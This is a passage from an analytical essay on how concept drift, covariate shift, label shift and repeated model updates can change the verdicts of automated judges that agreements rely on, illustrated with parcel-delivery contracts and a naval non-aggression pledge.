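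Expansionary drift is different. With the drone deliveries, comparing past files, however many, could not have shown how the two judges would treat a flight log. If drones come to carry 10% of parcels, judges that agreed on every file at signing may disagree on up to 10% of all files. Hinder and colleagues describe a small example with three kinds of evidence, only two of which occur at first. Two models can both classify those two perfectly and still disagree on the third.

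Oliveira and colleagues count such a region as having changed class. By their measure, each virtual drift in their artificial datasets changed the class of 23% to 35% of the input space, although the true boundaries never moved. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a learner has left to learn, but it would be a bad way to decide whether a term has changed, because nobody had yet assigned those cases to a class.

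In a drone delivery, the open question is whether the parcel reached the buyer, and the parties can phone fifty buyers to find out how reliable flight logs are. When a parcel is in a locker, everyone may know exactly where it is and still not know what the buyer owes, which more data won't settle. *A Practical Guide* still counts the arrival of a new label as virtual drift, provided that earlier cases keep their labels. This works only if the file records that a parcel went to a locker. Otherwise, locker cases look the same in the file as earlier cases but get a new label, which is real drift.

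Parties can prepare for new classes with a fallback, such as the CISG's rule of last resort that the seller delivers by placing the goods at the buyer's disposal. A similar clause in the parcel contract would arguably cover a locker once the buyer had the code. A broader fallback covers more cases but leaves more room for two judges to read it differently. A default that puts every unclassified case in one class is clearer but favours one side. For example, if everything unclassified counts as undelivered, the buyer gets free use of every new delivery method until the parties amend the contract.

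The parties could also let the judge decline to decide. Oliveira and colleagues propose a method that represents known cases as a set of bell-shaped clouds and checks whether a new case belongs to any of them. If not, the method can filter out cases that look like noise, then add a cloud for the new region without changing the old ones. A judge of deliveries could use such a check to return "not covered" and pass the file to both principals. Old precedents would stay in place while the parties settled the new cases. The seller would have to wait for its money, so the contract should specify who holds it in the meantime.

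### When the agreement changes the mix

Sometimes the agreement itself causes the shift, because people adapt in order to be classified favorably. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier, and "Contestant" sees it and may change his features, at a cost, before Jury classifies him. In the paper's opening example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents respond by filling the attic with unread books.

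In the model, a rejection is worth −1 and an acceptance +1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning one into the other. He changes his features only if that costs less than 2, and then makes the lowest-cost change that works. Similarly, if a signature costs a courier two euros of his time and a photo costs twenty cents, and the judge accepts both, he will take photos, and their share will rise without anyone cheating.

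Agents that change their behaviour to get a favourable classification usually change it only as much as they need to, so cases pile up just inside the boundary, where two judges are most likely to disagree. Suppose a non-aggression pledge counts any approach within 500 metres as a hostile act, and the two sides' radars can differ by 20 metres. If encounters are spread evenly between 0 and 10 kilometres, only 0.2% fall between 500 and 520 metres, where the sides could dispute the classification. If one side's captains then learn the rule and deliberately pass at 510 metres in 30% of encounters, the share open to dispute rises to about 30%, even though neither side's classifier has changed since the pledge was signed.

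Whether a strategic response is a covariate shift depends on how people improve their features. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call it gaming if the verdict changes but the true label doesn't, and improvement if both change. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, work out the effect on the probabilities. Gaming generally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), because some cases gain good features but keep their old labels. If people change only features that cause the label, P(Y|X) stays the same, and the result is a pure covariate shift.

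In a hypothetical batch of 300 parcels, 200 have a photo, and 90% of those arrived. The other 100 have no evidence, and 30% of those arrived. The judge accepts only parcels with a photo, so the couriers make sure that all 300 have one. If they fake the missing photos, 180 + 30 = 210 of the 300 parcels have arrived. This is real drift, because the share of photographed parcels that arrived has fallen from 90% to 70%. If they instead carry the 100 parcels to the right doorsteps and photograph them there, 270 have arrived, and the share is still 90%.

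The second result holds only if the 100 parcels don't differ from the others in some unrecorded way. Horowitz and Rosenfeld state this condition as the unobserved causes of the label being independent of the features. If most of the 100 go to streets where thieves watch the doorsteps, an honest photo is weaker evidence there, and part of the change is real drift.

Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a feature that is merely an effect can still encourage improvement, if the easiest way to change the feature is to change its cause. A delivery contract can therefore reward a signature. The signature doesn't make a parcel arrive, but the simplest way to get one is usually to bring the parcel to the person who should sign. A photo of a box on a step works less well because it is easier to produce without delivering the parcel.

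Strategic behaviour can also push cases into regions where nobody has data. Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated this with spam data in which increasing a certain feature helped at first but began to hurt beyond the range of the original cases. A method that anticipated gaming but assumed that labels stay fixed appeared to be 91.2% accurate, but its true accuracy was 84.0% because it had pushed some good cases past the point where the feature began to hurt.

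#### Stricter rules and repeated retraining

Hardt and colleagues' main remedy is to allow for gaming when setting the rule. Suppose delivery means a GPS position within 50 metres of the door, and a courier can shift the reported position by up to 30 metres for less than the payment. If the judge demands 20 metres, all parcels truly within 50 metres can still pass, and no others can. But an honest courier at 40 metres then has to fake his position to get paid. The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can infer a rule from its verdicts. Secrecy also hardly makes sense for an agreed term, since both parties have to know what they agreed to.

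Parties may prefer to let the judge learn as behaviour changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they are later applied to, with strategic classification as a special case. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) calls the result performative drift, which can be either covariate shift or real drift. For example, a hospital's triage system may change which patients come without changing what their symptoms mean, which is covariate shift. But if a warning that a patient will be readmitted leads to treatment that prevents it, the link between features and outcome has changed, which is real drift.

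An example of the second kind, adapted from a coin-tossing model by Perdomo and colleagues, shows the effect of repeated retraining. Suppose 70% of parcels to some district would arrive if the judge's forecast were 50%. The carrier sends better couriers where the judge expects success, so each point of forecast above 50% adds a quarter of a point to the true arrival rate. A forecast of 70% raises the rate to 75%. The judge retrains and forecasts 75%, which raises the rate to 76.25%, and so on until both settle at 76.7%. Retraining then changes nothing, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. They prove that retraining reaches this point if the training loss meets certain conditions and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model; otherwise it may never settle.

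A stable judge may not have the smallest error. In this example, the squared error is lowest if the judge forecasts 90%, because that raises the true rate to 80% and makes outcomes easier to predict. A judge trained to minimise its error on data shaped by its own forecasts would therefore learn to exaggerate. That may be acceptable in a forecast, but a seller in a district with a low forecast would have good reason to object.

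How often the judge retrains also affects who sets the standard. In the game of Jury and Contestant, Jury moves first and Contestant adapts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that this order can reverse if the decision-maker reacts faster than the people it classifies. If the judge retrains every night and couriers change their habits once a season, the couriers in effect move first, because they choose what evidence to supply and the judge adjusts to it. A frozen judge still moves first, but in some of the settings the paper analyses, both sides do better when the people being classified lead.

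## Label shift: when a class becomes rarer or more common

When relations between two hostile states improve, their patrols may meet as often as before, but fewer of the encounters are hostile. If hostile and harmless boats each behave as they used to, this is label shift. "Hostile act" still means what it meant when the agreement was signed, but an agent that responds automatically to every alarm will be wrong much more often, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

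### Fewer attacks, as many false alarms

Suppose that under the non-aggression pledge, A's patrol agent flags 95% of hostile acts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless events. At signing, 5% of events are hostile. After a year of good relations, 0.5% are. Out of every 100,000 events:

| | At signing | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile acts | 5,000 | 500 |
| Hostile acts flagged | 4,750 | 475 |
| Harmless events flagged | 1,900 | 1,990 |
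| Share of flags that are right | 71% | 19% |

The number of correct flags falls by 90%, but the number of false flags hardly changes because nearly all events were already harmless.

A can tolerate having only 19% of flags correct if a flag just makes an officer look at a screen, but not if a flag automatically releases A from the pledge. In a month with 100 events, all harmless, the chance that at least one false flag would release A is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, if the errors are independent. To bring the share of correct flags back to 71%, A would have to cut the false-flag rate from 2% to about 0.19% without missing more hostile acts.

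### Pledges about facts and pledges about probabilities

The fall in the base rate also changes what A should conclude from a single radar track. Suppose that at signing, a boat that turned towards a ship and switched off its transponder was just over 50% likely to be hostile. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, give the correction. One multiplies the old probability of each class by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

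hostile: 0.50 × 0.005/0.05 = 0.050

harmless: 0.50 × 0.995/0.95 = 0.524

P(hostile | track) = 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.524) = 0.087

The same track is now about 9% likely to be hostile.

Whether this changes what A owes depends on the agreement's wording. If A's promise lapses when B "commits a hostile act", what matters is whether the boat was in fact attacking, regardless of what other boats did that year. A judge who has only the boat's track should now be slower to conclude that it was attacking, but if a recording later proves that it was, then B's act did release A from the promise.

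If the promise lapses when the probability of a hostile act is above one half, the track met the condition at signing but no longer does, even though the judge reads it in the same way. The same is true of every track that would have scored between 50% and 91% at signing. A later recording doesn't change this, because the clause concerns what the evidence supported at the time.

A probability clause is also weak because its verdict depends on the base rate. If A assumes a base rate of 5% and B assumes 0.5%, they will reach opposite verdicts on the track even if they agree on everything visible in it. B can also lower the base rate on purpose. If it sends out ten times as many harmless patrols, the next boat that makes the same suspicious turn is only about 9% likely to be hostile. Now suppose a crisis raises the base rate from 5% to 50%. A track that is equally common among hostile and harmless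 boats is no evidence either way, yet it would reach 50%, so the clause would release A at the slightest provocation, when both sides most need the pledge.

The parties could base the clause on the evidence alone. For example, it could release A from its pledge when a boat's track is at least 19 times as common among hostile acts as among harmless events. Label shift doesn't change that ratio, so the suspicious turn meets the condition in both years. But this brings back the problem of the automatic flag, because boats that make the turn are now harmless 91% of the time. A pledge that depends on whether the act was in fact hostile, with time to investigate before A may act, seems safer than either.

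### Does the class cause the evidence?

These calculations assume that P(X|Y) has stayed the same. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, offer a way to judge when that is plausible. They assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how common the cause is. A change in the distribution of causes then gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change too.

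The kind of shift depends on whether a classifier predicts an effect from its cause or a cause from its effect. In causal prediction, the features X cause the label Y, so the mechanism is P(Y|X). For example, a classifier might predict how a cell will splice a gene from the genetic sequence. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery may be much the same. A change in P(X) is then covariate shift. In anticausal prediction, the label causes the features, so the mechanism is P(X|Y). For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and a program that reads the digit infers the intention from the image. If 7s become more common, which is label shift, they still look the same, but an ambiguous scrawl is now more likely to be a 7.

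Anticausal prediction seemed to be more common than causal prediction among classifiers in use, according to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), a later account of this research. Predicting hostile intent from the manoeuvres that a radar records is anticausal, because the intent causes the manoeuvres.

A contract under which a signed handover is delivery works differently. The signature doesn't cause delivery, it constitutes it, so P(delivered | signature) is 100% by definition. Only a new contract can change that. Even the stray parcels that strangers signed for after the fault at the depot count as delivered under this contract. (The buyers may regret agreeing to it.)

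The distinction is only a guide to what is likely to stay stable. Schölkopf and colleagues say that they prove no theorems, and they assume that no unobserved variable influences both cause and effect. They also credit earlier work by Storkey with cases in which both parts change. In one such case, people select the data by an effect of the features. If A's patrols used to log every encounter and now log only those that set off an alarm, then even though nothing has changed at sea, both P(Y) and P(X|Y) change in the logged events.

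Many files contain both causes and effects of the label. A patrol's file might record whether there is a diplomatic crisis, which makes hostile acts more likely, as well as the radar track, which results from them. Suppose that 9.5% of events are hostile during a crisis and 0.5% at calm times, and that at signing half of all events occur during a crisis. The overall base rate is then 5%. Later there is no crisis, and it is 0.5%. For the suspicious turn, the probability of hostility is:

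| What the judge sees | At signing | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The track alone | 50% | 9% |
| The track, during a crisis | 67% | (no such events) |
| The track, at a calm time | 9% | 9% |

A judge who sees only the track faces label shift and has to correct its probabilities for the lower base rate. For a judge who also knows about the crisis, the same events are covariate shift, and the old probabilities are still right. Applying the correction anyway would count the calm twice and put the probability at about 0.9%.

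According to *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018), covariate shift holds for mixed files of this kind only if the change in circumstances doesn't directly alter the features that are effects of the label. The end of the crisis meets this condition if attacks become rarer but each sort of boat still manoeuvres as before. If B also fits its whole fleet with faster engines, harmless boats may start to turn as sharply as hostile ones used to. Then neither P(Y|X) nor P(X|Y) is stable, and the parties need new labelled cases.

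A contract can also mix the two. Suppose a parcel counts as delivered if someone signed for it or if it actually reached the buyer. A signed parcel counts as delivered at any base rate, but a photo is only an effect of arrival. After a label shift, the parties would therefore have to reconsider the files that have only a photo, but not the signed ones.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

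To correct for label shift, the parties need the new base rate, but they may not know which recent events were hostile. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes the same difficulty in a clinic. A model is trained to recognise pneumonia from X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January, the unchanged model classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. The true figure may be higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends to classify uncertain cases as negative.

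Their method, Black Box Shift Estimation, needs only the model's verdicts. For the patrol agent it works like this:

1. At signing, the parties run the agent on events whose labels they know. It flags 95% of hostile acts and 2% of harmless events. Together with the shares it doesn't flag, these figures make up its confusion matrix.
2. Later, they count how many new events it flags. They don't need labels for these events. The flag rate turns out to be 2.465%.
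3. They look for the base rate π that would produce this flag rate:

0.02465 = 0.95π + 0.02(1 − π)

π = (0.02465 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.005

4. They divide the new base rates by the old ones, which gives weights of 0.1 for hostile and 1.047 for harmless, and use these to correct the probability for each track, as above. Lipton and colleagues also use such weights to retrain the model on its old data, where each hostile example would then count for a tenth as much.

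With more than two classes, the third step becomes a matrix equation, w = C⁻¹μ. C contains the share of cases at signing that had each combination of verdict and label, μ contains the share of later cases that received each verdict, and w is the list of weights.

The method works because the agent sees only the track. If hostile acts produce the same mix of tracks as before, the agent will flag the same share of them, and the same is true of harmless events. The agent doesn't have to be accurate. One that flagged 60% of hostile acts and 40% of harmless events would work in principle, though the estimate would need many more events.

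Unlabelled events are informative here only because the problem is anticausal. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that in causal prediction, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so more unlabelled data can't improve an estimate of P(Y|X).

### When the estimate goes wrong

Lipton and colleagues assume that P(X|Y) is the same as before, that every class that occurs later had already occurred at signing, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible only if the agent flags hostile and harmless events at different rates. If it flagged 10% of both, the flag rate would be 10% at any base rate, and step 3 would divide by zero. A new class, such as a boat that nobody controls, has no column in the matrix, so the calculation would attribute flags on such boats to the old classes.

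A change in P(X|Y) is more dangerous because it can produce a believable wrong answer. Suppose the fishing season brings boats that turn sharply, and the agent now flags 4% of harmless events instead of 2%. With a true base rate of 0.5%, the agent flags 4.455% of all events, and the method returns a base rate of 2.6%. The parties can't detect the error from the flag rate alone, since any rate between 2% and 95% fits some base rate. They get a warning only if the result is impossible. If the false-flag rate fell to 1%, the method would return a base rate of −0.6%.

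The agent's model also has to stay the same. If A installs a new model that flags 4% of harmless events, the estimate is again 2.6%, and B might be accused of a fivefold increase in hostile acts because of A's software update. The parties can avoid this by keeping the old version running for the estimate, or by measuring the new version's confusion matrix before they use it.

Even when every assumption holds, estimating the base rate of a rare class takes many events. With 1,000 new events, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.5 percentage points, as large as the base rate itself. With 100,000, it is 0.05 points. The 2% false-positive rate is also an estimate. If the parties measured it on 950 harmless events, it has a standard error of about 0.45 points, which later events will not reduce. Detecting a change in the base rate is much easier than estimating its new value. Among 1,000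 events, a fall from 5% to 0.5% cuts the expected number of flags from 67 to 25. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the shares of the verdicts change if and only if the base rates do.

Base rates may also keep changing. Baby and colleagues make a separate estimate of the base rate from each new event. In this example, a flagged event gives an estimate of 1.054 and an unflagged one gives −0.022. Neither is a possible base rate, but the estimates average 0.5% when 2.465% of events are flagged. A single estimate is too noisy to use, and a long average lags behind the true rate, so their method in effect averages over longer stretches when the base rate is steady and shorter ones when it is changing. Nobody has to specify in advance how much the rate will change. In their experiments, correcting a classifier this way often raised accuracy by 1–3% over earlier methods.

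Parties who insist on a probability clause could name such a procedure in the agreement and run it on shared data. They would then at least use the same base rate, though B could still dilute the data with harmless patrols.

### People widen a category when it becomes rare

So far the judge has applied the same standard to every track. A judge who compares each track with earlier ones will read it differently once the mix has changed, so label shift changes the standard. If the agreement makes that judge's verdict conclusive, that change is real drift by definition.

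In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people counted more faces as threatening when threatening faces became rarer. In one of seven studies, 48 Harvard students each saw 800 computer-generated faces for half a second apiece and decided whether each person was a threat. The faces came from a scale of 60 that earlier raters had judged to run from not very threatening to very threatening. For half of the students, 50% of the faces came from the threatening half of the scale throughout. For the rest, the share was 50% in the first 200 trials, fell in steps over the next 150, and stayed at 6% for the last 450. By the end, students in this second group were calling faces threats that they would have judged harmless at the start, while those in the stable group judged the same faces as they had before.

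The experiment is an unusually clean case of label shift. The researchers changed only how often they drew from each half of the scale. Since the halves don't overlap, P(Y|X) could not change at all. Only the students' standard moved. (Levari and colleagues add that no answer about a face is objectively correct, which is why they compared early and late verdicts on the same faces.)

The effect was hard to prevent. In similar studies, participants judged whether dots between purple and blue were blue. As blue dots became rare, they called more of the purple ones blue, even when the researchers had told them that blue dots would become less common and even when the change was abrupt. Asking them to be consistent didn't stop it. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants didn't either, though the effect was smaller in the group that could win it. When the share of blue dots rose from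 6% to 50%, participants counted fewer shades as blue. In the last study, 84 students played members of an ethics board. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

This effect works against a pledge. As hostile acts become rare, a suspicious turn is less likely to be hostile, but a human watch officer who behaves like these students becomes more likely to call it hostile. If the officer's false-flag rate rises from 2% to 4%, only 11% of flags will be right. Black Box Shift Estimation would again put the base rate at 2.6%, making hostile acts look more common than they are.

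Levari and colleagues accept that some categories should shift. For example, a shopper who can't find yellow bananas should accept speckled ones as ripe. But they argue that other categories, such as assault or a tumour, should stay constant. "Hostile act" and "delivered" should also stay constant, because the parties have tied obligations to them.

People can also err in the opposite direction. In simulated baggage screening, they miss more weapons when weapons are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback explains the difference. They cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% and analysed answers from 51 people, who each did the task both with and without feedback after every dot. The concept of blue widened without feedback and narrowed with it. They suggest that people without feedback notice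 how seldom they say yes and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms. In a second experiment, which used shapes, the concept didn't widen among people who had done the task with feedback first.

Telling a judge the truth about each case therefore does not guarantee a constant standard, because it may replace one change in the standard with the opposite change.

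### Do language models do the same?

Nobody appears to have run the study of faces, or a close copy of it, on a language model. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, tested for the effect in a neural network that processes items in sequence and has a single hidden unit. After training on data in which one class became rare, the network recognised only 61% of the rare class and virtually all of the common one, the reverse of the human effect. A system trained to minimise errors can do so by favouring the common class. The result is weak evidence about a large language model that reads a case file, because the network was so small.

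*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest test on language models. Four models graded batches of passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. The later passages had a true grade of 2 and were the same whether the earlier ones were all highly relevant or all irrelevant. With four earlier and four later passages, GPT-4 graded the later ones higher after irrelevant passages on nine of ten topics. On a question about the life cycle of fleas, with eight of each, its average grade was 2.1 after irrelevant passages and 1.0 after highly relevant ones. This matches the human pattern, in which borderline cases seem more like members of a class when clear members have been rare. The effect was mostly absent on one topic, and Llama 2 70B showed a slight reversal in the longest batches. The models are now old, and the mix of passages differed between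 batches instead of changing over time.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve newer models on code review, content moderation and judging whether meals were healthy. Each model judged the same items with no history and after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers in the same conversation. Those earlier answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. In 15.3% of comparisons, the model's usual verdict after the earlier answers differed from the one it gave with no history. Judgements shifted about twice as much on items the model was already unsure about, and five earlier answers had about the same effect as fifty. The direction of the average shift is less clear, because Temkit describes it as towards "no", but by the paper's own definition of the score it is towards "yes". The probabilities measured directly in two of the models also shifted towards "yes". The study therefore shows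 that earlier answers affect a model's verdicts, but not that models widen a category when it becomes rare.

Unlike a human judge, a language model can start afresh with every case. Temkit recommends a new conversation for each item, which leaves a frozen model with no recent cases for comparison. Parties who name a language model as judge should probably require a new conversation for each case, even though it costs more than judging cases in batches.

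The prompt can still bring in a comparison. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested a judge for a financial assistant and found that adding one scored example to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models read a sentence stating what share of the texts were written by AI, then judged whether each text was. Changing the stated share shifted the verdicts on the same texts. For base models, which haven't been trained further to act as assistants, the average shift would move a probability of 50% to between 54% and 80%, depending on the model. Models with that training shifted much more. Two patrols could therefore run the same frozen model on the same track and reach opposite verdicts because only one patrol's prompt mentions that attacks have become rare.

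## Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Researchers also classify drift by its speed and the path it takes. In the pledge between the two states, hostile acts became rarer over a year of good relations, but a sentence added to a patrol's prompt can change its verdicts overnight. Real drift, covariate shift and label shift can each happen in a day or over a year. The speed affects whether anyone can tell when an agreed term broke and which version of the judge decided a given case, but it does not determine whether the term is broken.

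### Magnitude and path length

Webb and colleagues base their definitions on a distance D(t, u) between the concepts at times t and u. They leave the choice of distance open but prefer a metric, which is never negative, is the same in both directions, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. For a judge, one can use the share of reference cases on which its versions at the two times give different verdicts, which *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) calls "churn". (Reference cases are a fixed set whose verdicts the parties recorded at signing.)

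The magnitude of a drift is the distance between its start and its end:

Magnitude(t, u) = D(t, u)

Path length counts all the movement in between. One cuts the period into n equal slices, adds up the distances across the slices, and lets n grow without limit:

PathLen(t, u) = lim Σ D(t + k(u − t)/n, t + (k + 1)(u − t)/n), summed over k from 0 to n − 1

If D is a metric, the path length is at least as large as the magnitude. For a judge that changes only at updates, the path length is the sum of the changes at each update.

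Total movement and net change can differ a lot. Of the two Sonnet updates that Sunkavalli tested, one moved up 45 points and the other moved down 133, for a total movement of 178 points and a net fall of 88. In Yu and colleagues' tests with a detailed rubric, Qwen's exact agreement with human labels on one set of passages fell from 48% in version 2.5 to 15% in version 3, then rose to 56% in version 3.5. Anyone who compared only versions 2.5 and 3.5 would see a gain of 8 percentage points and miss the drop in version 3.

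### The forms of drift

Webb and colleagues describe a stream of cases as a series of stable periods separated by periods of change. A period is stable if the concept stays the same for some minimum time.

| Form | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | The change between two stable concepts takes no longer than a limit δ | An operator replaces the judge on 1 June |
| Extended | The change takes longer than δ | Couriers grow careless over a year |
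| Gradual | During the change, the concept moves by at most μ in any span of length ν | A patrol widens the distance it treats as hostile by ten metres a month |
| Incremental | The concept moves steadily away from the old one and towards the new one | Lockers replace doorsteps street by street |
| Probabilistic | Cases come from either the old or the new concept, and the new one's share rises from 0 to 1 | A provider sends a growing share of files to a new version |
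| Blip | A concept lasts only a very short time | A backup model judges parcels for one day |
| Recurring | An earlier concept returns | An operator restores the old version after complaints |
| Cyclical | Concepts return in a fixed order | Photos become less reliable every December |

These forms overlap. The spread of lockers is extended and incremental, and also gradual if no month adds too many. The classification also depends on limits that Webb and colleagues leave to the user. For example, twelve monthly updates are twelve abrupt drifts if a month is long enough to count as stable, and part of one extended drift if it isn't.

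Papers disagree about the meaning of "gradual" nearly as much as they do about "virtual". Barboza and colleagues and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) use "gradual" for a transition during which two concepts coexist, and "incremental" for a single concept that changes continuously. Webb and colleagues call the first kind probabilistic drift. They distinguish it from gradual drift because the share of cases from the new concept can jump, say from 10% to 60% in a day, which is not gradual in any ordinary sense.

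### What a date settles

Suppose the buyer's agent stops accepting doorstep photos as proof of delivery, either suddenly, because its operator installs a new model on 1 June, or gradually, by becoming slightly stricter every month until the following May. Either way, it ends up rejecting the same parcels, and "delivered" has moved equally far from its agreed meaning. But if the parties then dispute a parcel from September, the sudden change is easier to investigate, because they know the new model judged the parcel and can run the old one on the same file. With the gradual change, the agent applied a standard between the old and final ones, and perhaps nobody can reconstruct it.

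The date of a model replacement is known only if someone records it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 access points for hosted models over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities each model gave to a single token, and revealed 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Two providers told the researchers they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

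Each verdict should therefore come with an identifier for the exact configuration that produced it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends something similar for software tests, along with keeping the baseline version runnable. Asking a new model to apply the old standard is a poor substitute. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), nine model configurations answered legal questions under older and newer versions of statutes. All nine scored above 70% under the new law and below 25% under the old law.

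A sudden change in the world can change verdicts slowly. Suppose couriers start faking photos on 1 June and the judge keeps learning, giving each case 99% of the weight of the next. By a formula in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), cases from before June still carry half the weight after 69 new ones, so there is no single date on which the judge's standard changed.

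Agents may also drift without any update. Rath (2026) suggests in *Agent Drift* that this happens as their conversation histories fill up, but the figures come entirely from simulation. Across 847 workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and tasks succeeded 87.3% of the time in stable systems but 50.6% in drifted ones. Some of the other comparisons are circular. Rath's stability index includes the rate of human intervention, so systems that need more intervention will tend to score lower by definition. The simulated decline also speeds up over time, whereas *Drift No More?* (2025), which measured real models in long conversations, found that their divergence from a reference levelled off. A judge that starts a new conversation for every case would avoid this source of drift.

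### Twelve small updates

A slow change flips few verdicts at a time, so the parties can adapt. But every step can look acceptable even when the total change is too large. Suppose the parties tolerate changed verdicts on up to 5% of the reference cases, and the provider updates the judge every month, flipping a different 1% of the cases each time. Each update is within the limit when compared with the previous version, but after six updates, 6% of the verdicts differ from the original ones.

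If the parties compare each version with the previous one, they find a 1% change every time and never raise an alarm. If they instead compare each version with the one at signing, they find changes of 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, and the total exceeds the tolerance at the sixth update. By the end of the year, 12% of the verdicts have changed.

The result holds even if some flips undo earlier ones. If each update flips a random 1% of cases, the expected share of cases classified differently than at signing is (1 − 0.98ᵏ)/2 after k updates, which is 4.8% after five updates, 5.7% after six and 10.8% after twelve. Steps this small are realistic for some models. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash within three and a half months, and Yu and colleagues found that, under their simpler prompt, only 2.3% of gradings went from right to wrong in the last step.

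A buyer who saw and approved each comparison has arguably consented to the whole 12%, but a buyer who relied on an automatic check that raised no alert has not.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a fixed reference for the same reason. If the parties want to replace it, they must run a "bridge test" that compares the new reference with the old one. Let ε be the largest loss that a version may show against the current reference, and ρₖ the largest loss allowed at replacement k. Lonkar proves, for tests that meet certain statistical conditions, that

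total loss since the first reference ≤ ε + Σ ρₖ

Parties who renew their baseline twelve times, with an allowance of 1% each time and 5% for the next version, have therefore allowed up to 17%. Lonkar's losses are falls in average scores, which can stay level while verdicts flip in both directions. But the same addition works for the share of changed verdicts, because that share is a metric. (Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent.)

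### Which measure should the contract use?

Later updates may undo earlier ones. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 parcels after each monthly update, and the reference cases are typical of them:

| Pattern of the twelve updates | Path length | Magnitude at the end | Largest magnitude | Parcels judged differently than at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each flips a new 1% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 780 |
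| The last six undo the first six | 12% | 0% | 6% | 360 |
| Every second one undoes the one before | 12% | 0% | 1% | 60 |

The magnitude shows whether the judge still gives the agreed verdicts today, so it is the right trigger for restoring an old version or renegotiating. But its return to zero by the twelfth month does not compensate a seller who lost a payment in the sixth.

Path length registers such reversals, but it is 12% in all three rows even though the number of affected parcels ranges from 60 to 780. Noise also inflates path length. If a frozen judge's labels differ between runs on 5% of cases, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did on one benchmark, its path length would reach about 60% after twelve monthly comparisons, while its measured magnitude would stay near 5%.

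The last column is the best guide to compensation. The parties can calculate it by running the version in use at signing on the files that later versions decided. A path length that is still high after correcting for noise would mainly be a sign that the judge is unsteady and that the parties should do this calculation.

Restoring the old version brings the magnitude of the drift back to zero but may make the judge less accurate. When Yu and colleagues moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the loss of correct gradings was 6.7%. If they had moved back, the loss would have been 21.8%. The parties may still prefer the old version because it is the one they agreed on.

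### Two versions at once

Lonkar recommends a "canary" stage, in which a new version handles only some requests or some users before it replaces the old one. During that time, the verdict on a file depends on which version receives it. Suppose the two versions disagree on 10% of files, and the provider sends a random share s of requests to the new one. If the buyer's agent and the seller's agent each submit the same file, they disagree with probability

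0.10 × 2s(1 − s)

The disagreement rate is 4.2% when s is 30%, peaks at 5% when s is 50%, and returns to zero when the rollout ends. If the provider splits by customer instead, the buyer's agent may get the new version and the seller's agent the old one for weeks. They will then disagree on the full 10%, though both may believe they are using the same judge.

A random split also gives sellers a reason to resubmit. If s is 30%, a seller whose file passes only under the old version has a 70% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 91% chance of passing within two. Counting only the first run would stop this, but the outcome would still depend on chance.

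It would be fairer to choose the version by a fact both parties can check, such as the date of dispatch. The old version would handle parcels sent before the switch, and the new version would handle later ones. Before the switch, the new version could run in what Lonkar calls shadow mode, which here means that it classifies the same files but its results don't count. The parties would then see which files it classifies differently while they can still object.

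Mixed versions are harder to handle at sea. If A's navy updates each ship when it comes into port, some ships will run different versions from others, and whether B's approach releases A from the pledge could depend on which ship B approached. The pledge should name one version for the whole fleet, and the navy should switch all ships to a new version on the same date.

### Changes that come back every year

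Suppose that every December temporary couriers make doorstep photos less reliable, so P(delivered | photo) falls from 90% to 75%, then recovers in January. Webb and colleagues would call this cyclical drift. Read and Žliobaitė define drift as unforeseeable, so they would not count this as drift. They consider a regular change, such as hotter weather every summer, to be "just part of the concept".

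Read and Žliobaitė's view is better for an agreement if the parties knew about the cycle when they signed. They can then add the month to the features. The month is more useful than the full date because records from earlier Decembers show what to expect in the next one. The contract might require a matching GPS position as well as a photo in December.

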